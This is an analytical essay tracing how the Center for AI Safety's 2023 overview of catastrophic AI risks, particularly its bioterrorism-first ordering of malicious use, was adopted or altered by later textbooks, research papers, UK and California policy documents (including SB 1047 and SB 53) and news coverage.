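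The new version gives a fuller account of the evidence. Grey and Segerie add Sandbrink's distinction between language models and design tools, as BlueDot had in 2023. In a footnote, they mention some limits of the MIT exercise that CAIS had left out. They also describe a 2023 test in which nearly all DNA suppliers filled disguised orders that screening should have stopped, a weakness that would exist without AI.

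They treat the commission's conclusion more skeptically than the web version does, because the conclusion describes what models could do in 2023. To show how quickly such findings become outdated, they cite a survey in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity predicted that AI wouldn't match top virology teams at troubleshooting until after 2030. Later testing found that it already had.

Grey and Segerie conclude that even specialists "consistently underestimate" progress in their own fields. One forecast isn't enough evidence for that, and the 2025 laboratory trial is a counterexample because specialists expected AI to help novices much more than it did. Experts may well underestimate what models know and overestimate what beginners can do with that knowledge. Grey and Segerie come close to this point when they warn that biology benchmarks often leave out the complications of real work.

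| Material on biology | BlueDot's 2023 reading | Jones's replacement | Atlas web chapter | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 molecules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 30,000 people and 15-month halving | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Risk proportional to number of capable people | Yes | No | No | No |
| Practical barriers to making a weapon | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence that AI added little at the time | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
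| Language models versus design tools | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Credit to CAIS | Yes | Yes | No | No |

All four texts include the chemical experiment. Only the one that reprinted the CAIS argument almost in full includes the claim about proportion, on which CAIS based its forecast of a huge increase in risk. The other three paraphrase the argument, keeping the striking numbers but omitting the reasoning.

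Biology also has a smaller share of the chapter than it had in the overview, where it was the longest part of malicious use. In the 2025 version, biology and hacking each take up about three of the 20 pages on misuse, while autonomous weapons take up six and attacks on AI systems take up eight. Biology comes first in the misuse category, but Grey and Segerie moved hacking and autonomous weapons into it, so it also covers other ways of killing people.

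Grey and Segerie's main categories are misuse, misalignment (AI systems that pursue the wrong goals) and systemic risks. CAIS had put propaganda and concentrated power under malicious use, but Grey and Segerie treat both as systemic. They class competition and accidents, the basis for two of CAIS's four categories, as "amplifiers" that make other risks worse. The chapter resembles CAIS's account most in how it begins its discussion of misuse, and much less in its overall categories of AI risk.

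### Two smaller teaching sites

Other online teaching materials copy the categories more faithfully. Clawdemy's *The four catastrophic risk categories*, an anonymous lesson, openly follows the structure of the CAIS textbook and quotes from it. For malicious use, it refers students to the CAIS website for "Hendrycks' framing on bioweapons and disinformation", which again puts bioweapons first. However, Clawdemy is too obscure to be good evidence of wide influence.

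On a training site run by DAIR.AI, the entry on the overview by Hendrycks and colleagues lists the four categories in their original order. None of the entry's first four key points mentions biology. They cover the categories, the intended readers, the use of concrete scenarios and the paper's place in policy debates.

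## What did later research papers take from it?

The overview had 225 citations on Google Scholar on November 21, 2025, according to the March 2026 version of *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), which describes a database of AI risks compiled from 74 documents. The overview was the ninth most cited of those documents that Google Scholar indexes. The most cited, a 2021 paper by Laura Weidinger and colleagues on the harms of language models, had 1,106 citations. The overview had more citations than the paper by Shevlane and colleagues on testing for dangerous capabilities (173) and Yampolskiy's much older taxonomy (138). The count is now a year old, so the current figure is almost certainly higher.

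The Google Scholar citation count shows that many researchers know of the overview, but it is little evidence of whether they adopted its framing. An author might cite the overview to use its categories, to disagree with them, or just to support the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe, and Google Scholar counts all of these equally. The count also leaves out uncredited borrowing. Grey and Segerie's *The AI Risk Spectrum*, for example, reuses a sentence from the overview without crediting CAIS for it.

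Three papers from 2025 and 2026 use the overview in different ways. One cites it in passing, another names its four categories, and the third breaks it up into separate risks. They aren't a random sample of the papers that cite it, since all three list or classify dangers from AI, which makes CAIS's categories more relevant to them than to, say, a paper testing a new training method.

Two of the three papers are also connected. Ze Shen Chin, who wrote the paper that names the categories, cites the AI Risk Repository and thanks Peter Slattery for feedback, and the repository now includes Chin's paper. Both projects received money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving. So the three papers can show what kinds of borrowing happen, but not how common each kind is.

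### A citation in passing

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues against a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), partly because AGI would bring several independent catastrophic risks, some of which would remain even if it did what its developers wanted. The paper cites the overview in a parenthesis just before its own list of risks: "for related lists, see Critch & Russell (2023), and Hendrycks et al. (2023)".

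The first of those two lists, the June 2023 taxonomy, ends with criminal and state weaponization, while CAIS's starts with malicious use. Recommending both in the same parenthesis doesn't endorse either order.

*Against racing to AGI* also describes a different kind of misuse, in which a person or group gains control of AGI and uses it to take over the world. This is closer to CAIS's subsection on concentrated power than to bioterrorism. The paper cites three other works from 2023 and 2024 for this scenario. It also describes how countries might go to war to stop their rivals from getting AGI, and how people might gradually hand over power to AI systems that each do what their users want.

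### The four categories as one scheme among seven

Chin gives more detail in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, which came out in September 2025. The overview, Chin writes, "organizes catastrophic AI risks into four categories", and the paper lists all four in CAIS's order. But this is the fifth of seven schemes in one paragraph. Chin comments that the categories in this literature seem "fairly subjective" and goes on to model a different set of risks:

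1. chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons
2. cyberattacks
3. a sudden loss of control over AI
4. a gradual loss of control
5. environmental damage from the energy that AI uses
6. conflict between countries that are racing to develop AI

Chin puts weapons first, and the example Chin works through in detail is biological. This looks a lot like the bioterrorism-first order, but Chin's explanation for it doesn't involve CAIS. The first three risks are the ones leading AI companies usually test their models for, and they are in the same order as in a list by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behavior.

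So Chin probably took the order from the companies' safety practices. CAIS may have influenced those practices, but Chin offers no evidence that it did, and Anthropic had begun studying biological misuse months before the overview appeared. By 2025, a researcher could list biological weapons near the top just by following what companies test.

The biological example also suggests other sources, since it doesn't mention the Tokyo attack, the 30,000 people who can make pathogens or the 40,000 molecules. Chin's historical precedent is the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people and infected 17 others in the United States. Investigators concluded that the sender had expert knowledge and sophisticated equipment, so the case better illustrates what a skilled insider can do than what a novice could do with AI. Chin nevertheless uses it to raise the worry that less skilled people might one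 day manage something similar.

CAIS had concentrated on chatbots, whereas Chin's scenario starts with a biological design tool. Chin cites both the review by Peppin and colleagues, which found little support for a large effect from chatbots, and a 2025 paper by Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, who think recent models can give significant guidance to someone developing a bioweapon. Chin adds that nobody had credibly claimed that AI models were suggesting new ways to make one, which is more cautious than CAIS's prediction about knowledge that isn't available online.

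Chin's classification of CBRN weapons is hard to defend. The paper describes each risk along seven dimensions, including whether the harm stays mostly among the people directly involved or spreads to outsiders. Chin puts CBRN weapons in the first group, along with cyberattacks, but a pandemic mostly harms people who had nothing to do with releasing the pathogen.

Chin keeps less of CAIS's other categories than of its first. Organizational risks have no equivalent among Chin's six categories. The AI race, second in the overview, becomes conflict between countries and comes last. Surveillance by authoritarian governments gets one sentence, among the risks that Chin considers similar to CBRN weapons.

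"Environmental" has also changed meaning. In the overview, competition between companies or countries is an "environmental/structural" cause of risk, while in Chin's paper, environmental risk means carbon emissions from data centers. Slattery and colleagues warn that writers on AI risk often use the same name for different dangers. A search for shared terms would therefore find some false matches between CAIS and later papers.

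### Sudden and accumulating disasters

In the same review of earlier schemes, Chin describes the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative existential risks. A decisive risk comes from a single overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI system. An accumulative risk builds as smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to cope, until some critical event sets off a catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* uses the idea of accumulative risk to define gradual loss of control.

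Kasirzadeh classifies disasters by how they unfold, while CAIS classifies them by cause. CAIS's malicious use category includes both of Kasirzadeh's types. An engineered pandemic would be fairly sudden, whereas propaganda and concentrated power would do most of their damage over years.

The two kinds can also interact. If years of disinformation had left people unwilling to trust health officials, a biological attack that a country could otherwise have contained might become the critical event. An author who follows Kasirzadeh's account would have good reason to explain the slow damage before the attack, whereas CAIS explains the attack first.

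### How the AI Risk Repository took the overview apart

The AI Risk Repository's researchers, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland, copied 1,725 risks from the 74 documents and classified each one that had enough detail, once by cause and once by subject. This separates the overview's risks from the order in which CAIS presented them. People who browse the database through its website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, can look up a subject without seeing that order.

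Slattery and colleagues first cite the overview in the second sentence of their introduction, which says that possible risks range widely, "from plagiarism to pandemics". The overview is their reference for pandemics. Their choice of this example from a paper that covers so much else may mean that biology is what readers remember, though they also needed a disaster that contrasted with plagiarism, and the alliteration probably helped. Their sentence also doesn't mention terrorists, and biological disasters appear under all four of CAIS's categories.

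The fourth of the repository's seven domains, "Malicious actors & misuse", has three subdomains. The first covers disinformation, surveillance and influence, the second covers cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, and the third covers fraud and targeted manipulation. PromptRiskDB's *Bioterrorism*, a copy of the database entry on another website, shows CAIS's bioterrorism risk in the second subdomain. PromptRiskDB lists the overview's entry on persuasive AI in the first. Bioterrorism, which came first in CAIS's account of malicious use, therefore comes after disinformation here, in a subdomain that starts with cyberattacks. PromptRiskDB lists 72 entries in that subdomain, and bioterrorism is one of two from the overview.

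The entry also lists AI, rather than a human, as the cause of the risk. This is strange for terrorism, but the researchers classified each risk by the wording of the original document instead of guessing what its authors meant. The sentence they copied from CAIS begins with "AIs with knowledge of bioengineering" and doesn't mention an attacker, although terrorists were central to CAIS's argument. One person classified each risk, and the team hasn't tested whether outsiders would make the same choices.

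Slattery and colleagues also wrote a description of each subdomain, based on the documents in the database. They cite the overview ten times in these descriptions.

| Subdomain | What they cite the overview for | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | Companies that put profit or influence before society's interests, and military arms races | 4 |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | Disinformation as an existing problem, and more personal and convincing messages | 2 |
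| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Bioweapons becoming easier to design | 1 |
| Centralized power | Censorship, oppression and surveillance | 1 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | Technical obstacles to making AI share human goals | 1 |
| Dangerous capabilities | Loss of control over AI | 1 |

Later papers cite CAIS on competition four times as often as on bioweapons. This fits CAIS's view that AI races are the most likely source of an existential catastrophe. Researchers had plenty of other sources on weapons, since 60 percent of the 74 documents include something from the subdomain on cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. That figure doesn't show how many documents mention biology, because the subdomain groups biology with hacking.

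The description of that subdomain starts with cyberattacks. It cites the 2022 paper by Hendrycks and Mazeika for these, among other sources, but not the 2023 overview, in which CAIS had moved hacking under the AI race. Bioweapons come later, followed immediately by the drug-discovery experiment, so the description jumps from biology to chemistry just as CAIS did. Slattery and colleagues cite a separate source for the experiment and say that a company used AI "to develop 40,000 chemical nerve agents". Nobody made the molecules, so this is a bigger exaggeration than anything CAIS wrote about the experiment.

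### Likenesses that have other explanations

The repository's classification by cause separates intentional from unintentional risks, much as CAIS separates malicious use from accidents. This similarity comes from a shared source rather than from CAIS's influence. Slattery and colleagues started from Yampolskiy's taxonomy, which CAIS had also used for its four causes. They chose it because it was simple, comprehensive and often cited.

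Their domain of malicious actors and misuse also has an earlier origin. They started their classification by subject from a 2022 taxonomy of language model risks by Weidinger and colleagues, which had "Malicious Uses" as the fourth of its six areas. "Malicious use" was a common heading before CAIS adopted it, so a later paper with that heading didn't necessarily get it from the overview.

"Unleashing AI Agents" is a much more distinctive phrase. PromptRiskDB has an entry from another paper about language models under the category "Malicious Use and Unleashing AI Agents", which combines the titles of CAIS's section and its second subsection. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But the entry's first example is information warfare, in which people use language models to produce deceptive or unlawful content. It then describes agents that carry out a user's commands without considering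 the damage. If the headings did come from CAIS, disinformation replaced bioterrorism as the opening example.

The repository can't show how many researchers adopted CAIS's four categories. The team looked for documents that proposed their own classifications and excluded those that only cited or discussed existing ones, so a paper that used CAIS's scheme unchanged would not qualify.

### How could someone measure the influence?

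A recent study of a different question suggests a way to do it. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined 3,555 papers, about half from AI ethics and half from AI safety, to find out how much each field engages with the other. An AI model, GPT-6 Luna, read all but 19 of the papers and scored them from 1 to 4. A paper scored 1 if it never addressed the other field, 2 if it only mentioned or cited it in passing, 3 if it discussed the other field's positions, and 4 if those positions were its main subject. Papers also got a score for how well they combined the two fields' ideas. From the two scores, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified 95.4 percent of the papers as disengaged from the other field.

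A similar scale could separate passing citations of the overview from real use of its ideas. Researchers could also record which misuse comes first in each paper that cites the overview and in similar papers that don't. They would need the full texts, because titles and abstracts seldom show this. If bioterrorism comes first equally often in both groups, CAIS probably wasn't the reason for that order.

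A difference between the groups would be harder to interpret. Authors who already worry about bioterrorism may be more likely to cite the overview, so they might have used the same order without reading it. Comparing their papers from before and after June 2023 would show whether any of them changed their order.

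## What did policy briefings and bills take from it?

Policy writers who cite the overview use different parts of it. A Future of Life Institute web page and a briefing for people who work on democracy both repeat some of what it says about bioterrorism. The UK government and the House of Lords Library cite it only on the danger of losing control of AI. CAIS's political arm co-sponsored a California bill that listed weapons of mass destruction before other harms, but the overview isn't the most likely source of that order.

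### The Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published *Catastrophic AI Scenarios* (Eisenpress, 2024) on its website. The article starts with "risks from bad actors" and puts bioweapons first among them. It ends by recommending the Center for AI Safety's overview as "an academic survey of risks" and gives the page numbers of the overview's five stories, starting with the bioterrorism story on page 11.

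This borrows the stories, with acknowledgment, but not the order. It also gives the stories more authority than Hendrycks and colleagues did, since they had said they were using a simplified style for a wide audience. A reader who turns straight to page 11 finds a fictional attack and has to turn back for the evidence.

Eisenpress could have taken the order from the overview too, but the passage on bioweapons has other sources. It begins with Dario Amodei's warning to Congress in July 2023, then describes the drug-discovery experiment that produced 40,000 molecules. Like CAIS, Eisenpress puts this chemical experiment under bioweapons, apparently a shared mistake. But Eisenpress also uses the study's own term, "biochemical weapons", so both could have taken the classification from the study.

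Eisenpress is fairly careful about the molecules, saying only that many were *predicted* to be deadlier than existing chemical weapons. But the page also says researchers "found" that openly releasing future models will spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents, although this is a forecast.

The page has three headings, while CAIS has four categories. "Risks from bad actors" corresponds to malicious use, and "Rogue AI" corresponds to the CAIS category of almost the same name. "Systemic risks" covers much of what CAIS put under the AI race, including AI in nuclear command and a gradual handover of the economy to machines. Organizational risks have no heading, although Eisenpress recommends the CAIS story about weak safety culture.

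The biggest change is in the first category, where Eisenpress leaves out propaganda and concentrated power and discusses only bioweapons and then cyberattacks, which CAIS had covered in its section on the AI race. The evidence for cyberattacks is better than the evidence for bioweapons. In October 2023, the US State Department said it had observed North Korean and other actors trying to use AI to write malicious software. For bioweapons, Eisenpress has a computer experiment, a warning from a chief executive and some research on what models might do.

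Eisenpress says the page covers only "a few examples where the danger is already visible", not necessarily the most likely risks. If the standard is visible danger, hacking should probably have come first.

Later that month, the institute published *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2024), a brief for US policymakers that uses the same experiment. The brief cites the original study and an article in The Verge, and none of the footnotes to its analysis of the problem leads to CAIS. It also mentions that the program needed only a 2015 Mac. Chaudhry and Klein correctly treat the experiment as evidence about chemical weapons, but they exaggerate its result when they say the software was able to "find 40,000 toxins".

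Chaudhry and Klein recommend that companies keep hazardous information out of training data. This has the same aim as CAIS's advice to remove biological capabilities from general-purpose systems, but the idea is obvious enough that the two groups could have had it separately.

### Two briefings that cite CAIS

The clearest copy of CAIS's order is in Alex Read's *Annex A*, a supplement to a policy brief from the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a UK public body that supports democracy abroad. *Annex A* credits CAIS and lists all four categories in their original order. It takes the definitions almost word for word from the overview's abstract, changing "AIs" to "AI systems". Its examples of malicious use are, in order, bioweapons, propaganda, and censorship and surveillance that help concentrate power.

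Read gives bioweapons a single line, noting that CAIS mentions them first but offering no remedy and no evidence to help readers judge whether they belong first. Read's examples of what a catastrophe might look like are two thought experiments by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI system does enormous damage while trying to cure cancer or repair the oceans.

The supplement then quotes critics, which the overview's readers would have found useful, but most of them answer a different argument. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said it was premature to discuss making AI safe before anyone had a basic design for even "dog-level AI". His objection applies to fears about superintelligent machines but not to bioterrorism, because a terrorist might get dangerous advice from a program that is much less capable than a dog in most respects. The Distributed AI Research Institute's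 complaint that catastrophic risks distract from present harms applies to both fears.

The House of Lords Library used another part of the overview altogether. It prepared a briefing for a debate in January 2026 on whether advanced AI would remain controllable, a question prompted by a warning from the head of MI5. The briefing cites four pages of the October 2023 revision and summarizes CAIS's advice on rogue AIs:

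- keep autonomous AI out of the riskiest uses, such as running critical infrastructure
- agree on an international off switch
- make cloud computing companies liable for escaped AI systems that run on their hardware
- support safety research.

The briefing left out terrorists, which made sense because the debate was about control. But a member of the Lords could read it and see CAIS's name without learning that CAIS had a view on bioterrorism.

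### The UK government's papers on frontier AI

In October 2023, shortly before hosting an international summit on AI safety, the UK government published *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper on the most capable AI models. None of its 279 notes cites the overview, although the paper quotes CAIS's May 2023 statement and cites a 2021 paper that Hendrycks coauthored on unsolved problems in AI safety.

The paper covers societal harms first, then misuse, then loss of control. Within misuse, it covers biological and chemical weapons, then cyberattacks, then disinformation. This apparent bioterrorism-first order is probably not a ranking, because the sentence that introduces the misuse sections mentions cyberattacks first and weapons last.

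For biology, the UK government relies mainly on a then-forthcoming report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative. It also cites the MIT classroom exercise and Jonas Sandbrink's paper on chatbots and design tools. It says that experts disagreed about the size of the danger, and that nobody yet knew whether the models added anything beyond a web search because studies hadn't controlled for this. The Center for AI Safety's overview cites the same exercise without these caveats.

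The discussion paper more closely resembles CAIS's second subsection on malicious use, which is about people who deliberately release harmful AI agents. It also raises the possibility that somebody will give an AI system a dangerous goal, and mentions people who see AI as humanity's natural successor. But it puts this under loss of control and cites a talk by the AI scientist Richard Sutton. CAIS was also citing Sutton by that October, so he could easily be a common source.

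A companion paper, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, does cite the overview, as one of three sources for the ways AI might cause a catastrophe. It describes a system whose goals harm people, a single company's model that fails after coming to control several key systems, and a society that depends on AI it no longer understands. Bioterrorism isn't among them. The reference numbers on the web page are off by one, so the number given in the text leads to a different paper.

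Terrorists do appear elsewhere in the companion paper, in one of five imagined scenarios for 2030. In that one, developers have released powerful AI agents openly, and intelligence services start to notice terrorist groups trying to make bioweapons with them. CAIS's story also has extremists who get hold of an AI model, but they get it through a leak, and the UK government covers the idea in only part of a sentence, which is too little to suggest copying.

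### SB 1047

CAIS had a more direct role in California. In 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), lists the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as one of three co-sponsors. In California, a sponsor is an outside organization that proposes a bill or helps develop it, so CAIS had an opportunity to influence the text.

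The first harm in the bill's March 2024 version is the use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon to cause mass casualties. The second is cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause at least $500 million of damage. The third is conduct by an AI model acting autonomously that causes at least that much damage and would be criminal if a human did it. The last item covers other threats of similar severity. The version that legislators passed that summer kept this order in its definition of "critical harms", according to a summary by Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog.

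This list keeps very little of the overview's account of malicious use. Biological weapons are one of four kinds of weapon in the first item, listed after chemical ones. Hacking appears next to weapons, but the overview put it under a race between states. Propaganda, surveillance and concentrated power are missing.

The bill's supporters didn't put bioterrorism first either. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, an explainer on the campaign's website, begins with cyberattacks and puts CBRN weapons last. When Wiener defended the bill to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, his examples were shutting down the electric grid and then building a chemical weapon. These were good opportunities to open with bioterrorism, which suggests that CAIS's allies didn't think it important to do so.

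SB 1047's remedies are closer to CAIS's. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted developers to show that the risk was minimal before an open release, and to be legally liable for harm. The March version of the bill required developers to determine whether they could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities, and to adopt safeguards if they couldn't. It also let the state's attorney general sue them. These similarities are better evidence of CAIS's influence than the order of harms, but they aren't conclusive. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes another group, TechEquity, as saying that the burden of proof must lie with developers, so CAIS wasn't alone in wanting this.

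The bill was also more careful than the overview about what AI adds. It counted a capability as hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. The overview's forecast about bioterrorism includes no such test of uplift.

SB 1047 would not have covered the overview's main example of AI-designed weapons, a program that proposed 40,000 molecules and ran on an old Mac. The bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a threshold that no existing model had reached, and a later version added a minimum training cost of $100 million. It was aimed at future general-purpose models that might advise an attacker, and specialized design tools like the molecule program were far too small to be covered.

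### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, partly because of this threshold. Newsom (2024) warned that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the large ones, or more so, and that the bill could give people a false sense of security. Opponents led by the California Chamber of Commerce had made a similar argument that spring. Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in risky settings or with sensitive data, and said regulation should be based on evidence of what AI systems can do.

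The veto message never mentions biological or chemical weapons, even though they were in the first item of the bill's definition. Newsom's list of "current, rapidly evolving risks" starts with threats to democracy, followed by misinformation and deepfakes, online privacy, critical infrastructure and jobs. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He could have made all his objections while believing the argument about bioterrorism, so the veto wasn't a rejection of it.

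### SB 53 and the older category

A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener that focuses on transparency. Its definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident (California Assembly, 2025). That threshold is much lower than CAIS's idea of a catastrophe. The Tokyo subway attack, which severely injured 54 people, would meet it if an AI model had contributed in one of the ways the law describes.

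| Text | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, definition of harms | CBRN weapons | Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Crimes by an AI model acting autonomously |
| SB 1047 campaign explainer | Cyberattacks | Autonomous crime | CBRN weapons |
| SB 53, definition of catastrophic risk | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons | Cyberattacks and serious crimes without human supervision | A model that evades its developer's or user's control |

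SB 53 has its own test of uplift, which, according to the California Assembly, excludes information already available in much the same form from a public source. A chatbot that only repeated a published laboratory protocol, roughly as happened in the MIT exercise, might therefore not meet the test.

Both definitions list CBRN weapons first, but that is weak evidence that either order came from CAIS. Governments grouped these weapons together long before chatbots were a concern. In 1948, a United Nations commission defined weapons of mass destruction as atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, along with any future weapons of similar destructive power. A legislator listing the worst uses of a new technology will naturally start with that category.

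The bills also had a recent American precedent. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI defined the models of greatest concern by three dangers: help with CBRN weapons, powerful cyberattacks, and evasion of human control. SB 53 lists nearly the same three in the same sequence. SB 1047 used the executive order's computing threshold, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee points out, so its drafters certainly consulted the order. The order came out four months after the overview, so CAIS could in principle have influenced it, but Anthropic and others were giving Washington similar warnings at the time.

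The usual signs of copying don't help much with laws, because a statute has no room for the Tokyo anecdote or the figure of 30,000 people who can make pathogens, and its drafters choose established legal terms over distinctive phrases. The one small hint of a preference for biology is that the findings in a late version of California's *SB 1047* list "biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons" in that order, although the bill's definition of harms puts chemical weapons first. CAIS might have suggested that wording, but it might also have come from someone else who had COVID-19 in mind.

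## What did journalists take from it?

Journalists mostly repeated the Center for AI Safety's (CAIS) general warning that AI could cause a catastrophe. Two outlets that covered the overview itself in 2023 kept its four categories, but Fox News Digital put bioterrorism first and The Decoder, a German technology news site, put it last. CAIS seems to have received much more attention a few weeks earlier for its one-sentence statement, and the weapons reporters usually mentioned then were chemical.

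### Before the overview

The articles from April and May 2023 drew on CAIS's older list of eight hazards, which began with weaponization. Business Insider covered all eight and called them speculative in its headline. It reported that Hendrycks described such risks as "future-oriented" and often thought to be unlikely. He told its reporter by email that the uncertainty was no reason to assume the dangers were further away. Its article quoted nobody who disagreed with him.

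CAIS's statement at the end of May didn't explain how AI might cause extinction, so reporters who wanted an explanation turned to the CAIS website. They found much the same list there but used less of it. The BBC chose four scenarios. The PA news agency also covered four in *Artificial intelligence warning over human extinction* (Reynolds, 2023), starting with new chemical weapons and aerial combat, but MailOnline's *A.I. ‘could wipe out humanity’* named fake news that starts a war before it named chemical weapons.

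Some outlets may not have drawn on CAIS directly. IBTimes UK's *AI pioneers claim AI could bring about the extinction of humanity* reads like a paraphrase of the BBC's report. The BBC wrote that some people considered the fears "overblown", and IBTimes UK wrote that they "have been over-elaborated". Both then introduced the CAIS website's "possible disaster scenarios", beginning with weaponization.

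The BBC gave the example of drug-discovery tools that could build chemical weapons. This exaggerated what the well-known experiment had shown, but the BBC avoided the mistake CAIS made about three weeks later, when it presented the experiment as biology. Readers who first heard of CAIS through coverage of the statement would have learned about chemical weapons rather than engineered pandemics.

The BBC also quoted three critics, but none discussed weapons. Yann LeCun said AI researchers commonly reacted to such prophecies by "face palming". Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, said current AI was nowhere near capable enough for these disasters to happen. Elizabeth Renieris of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI was more worried about unfair automated decisions and misinformation. Misinformation was also on CAIS's list, so she and CAIS disagreed less than the article's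 structure suggests. Hendrycks replied that work on today's problems could help with later ones.

Nello Cristianini, a professor at the University of Bath, criticized CAIS's list most directly. In *How Could AI Drive Humanity Extinct?*, he wrote that weaponization was the only one of the eight hazards with a clear connection to extinction, and he pointed out that chemical weapons are already banned. A ban may not stop a terrorist group, but Cristianini had identified a gap in the argument, because a chemical weapon is very unlikely to kill everyone.

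An engineered pandemic answers his question better, and CAIS put one first in the overview later that month. CAIS probably wasn't responding to him, since a paper that long must have been well under way by then.

### Two reports on the overview

Fox News Digital published its story on June 28, 2023, and local Fox stations carried it too. FOX 10 Phoenix's version, *Tech experts outline the four ways AI could spiral into worldwide catastrophes* (2023), has a section on each of the four categories, in CAIS's order. Under malicious use, it lists bioterrorism, then misinformation and propaganda, then the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents. It also repeats CAIS's remedies, beginning with better biosecurity.

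Fox left out the last part of CAIS's account of malicious use, which covers concentrated power. This made malicious use look more like a problem of terrorists and other outsiders than it does in CAIS's overview.

The main example is the Tokyo subway attack. Fox repeats CAIS's casualty figures and the apocalyptic motive, but it omits the word "seriously", which corrects CAIS's error about the injuries, probably by accident. It does not mention that the liquid was a chemical weapon. The next paragraph moves forward "nearly 30 years" to an AI system that helps someone create a bioweapon, so readers could easily think the cult had used a bioweapon too.

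Fox also repeated CAIS's hypothetical example of a research team openly releasing a biological AI system. It didn't include the figures of 30,000 people, 15 months or 40,000 molecules, or the claim about instructions from ChatGPT. This left out some weak evidence, but Fox gave readers no other evidence about how much AI could help an attacker.

Fox places cyberattacks under the AI race, as the overview does, but its section on malicious use has a photograph of a hacker. This suggests that somebody at Fox found hacking a natural illustration of malicious use.

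Fox interviewed only Hendrycks, who said the paper was for a wide audience that included policymakers. He hoped government leaders would find it useful. Fox quoted no critics and attributed the claims to CAIS without checking them against their sources.

The Decoder's *The four categories of catastrophic AI risks* is much shorter. It gives each category one bullet point, in the original order, and its examples of malicious use are "propaganda, censorship and bioterrorism". CAIS's own website summary lists new pandemics first, then propaganda and censorship. The Decoder may have wanted to start with more familiar harms, or its writer may not have thought the order mattered. Its readers would learn CAIS's categories but not that CAIS started with biology.

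The Decoder introduced the paper with the question "How will the world end?", although CAIS's idea of a catastrophe includes disasters that most people would survive. It quoted no critic and didn't examine any of the evidence. It also changed "rogue AIs" to "Renegade AI", perhaps in translation from German, so a later text that lists the four categories with this unusual name probably got them from The Decoder.

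### Gizmodo's bioweapons slide

A journalist could also put bioweapons first without using CAIS's work. In October 2023, Gizmodo (2023) turned the UK government's discussion paper on frontier AI into nine slides headlined *This AI Threat Summit Is a Doomer’s Paradise*. The first slide was *Evil-Doers Could Use AI to Create Deadly Biological or Chemical Weapons*. The UK paper discussed harms to society before misuse, so Gizmodo must have moved the weapons to the front itself.

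Gizmodo more or less explained why it put bioweapons before other harms, joking that no good AI doomsday story would be complete without them. The slides that follow cover unreliable information and fake kidnappings, including a real case in which a scammer imitated an Arizona teenager's voice to convince her mother that the girl was in danger. If Gizmodo had ordered the slides by how well documented the harms were, the kidnapping slide would have come before the one on bioweapons.

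Gizmodo was skeptical mainly of the UK paper's later parts. It called a loss of control over AI highly unlikely and cited the linguist Emily Bender, who thinks such warnings distract from real harms. It raised no similar objection in its slide on bioweapons. That slide quotes the paper's statement that AI systems can give instructions for laboratory work, but omits the UK government's warning that nobody yet knew whether this offered anything beyond a web search.

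The paper's reviewers were also more skeptical than Gizmodo's headline suggests. The UK government thanked Narayanan, a critic quoted by the BBC in May, for his comments, though it said the paper didn't represent the reviewers' views.

| Report in 2023 | Categories | Position of biology | Examples of weapons or attacks | Critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business Insider, April | CAIS's eight older hazards | Absent | Cyberattacks, nuclear silos | None |
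| BBC, May | Four of the eight | Absent | Chemical weapons | Three, none on weapons |
| Reynolds, May | Four of the eight | Absent | Chemical weapons, aerial combat | None |
| FOX 10 Phoenix, June | All four new categories | First | Tokyo attack, misused research system | None |
| The Decoder | All four new categories | Last example of malicious use | Bioterrorism, automated warfare | None |
| Gizmodo, October | None of CAIS's | First of nine slides | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks | One, on loss of control |

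### Coverage since 2023

The podcast episode *Dan Hendrycks on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), from the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, kept more of CAIS's order than either news report on the overview. This isn't surprising, since the guest had helped write the overview. The episode's contents list starts with bioengineering, followed by AI agents, the prevention of autocracy, the AI race, organizations and, after two other subjects, rogue AI. Biology came first but took only about six minutes, compared with nine for autocracy and nearly 20 for organizations.

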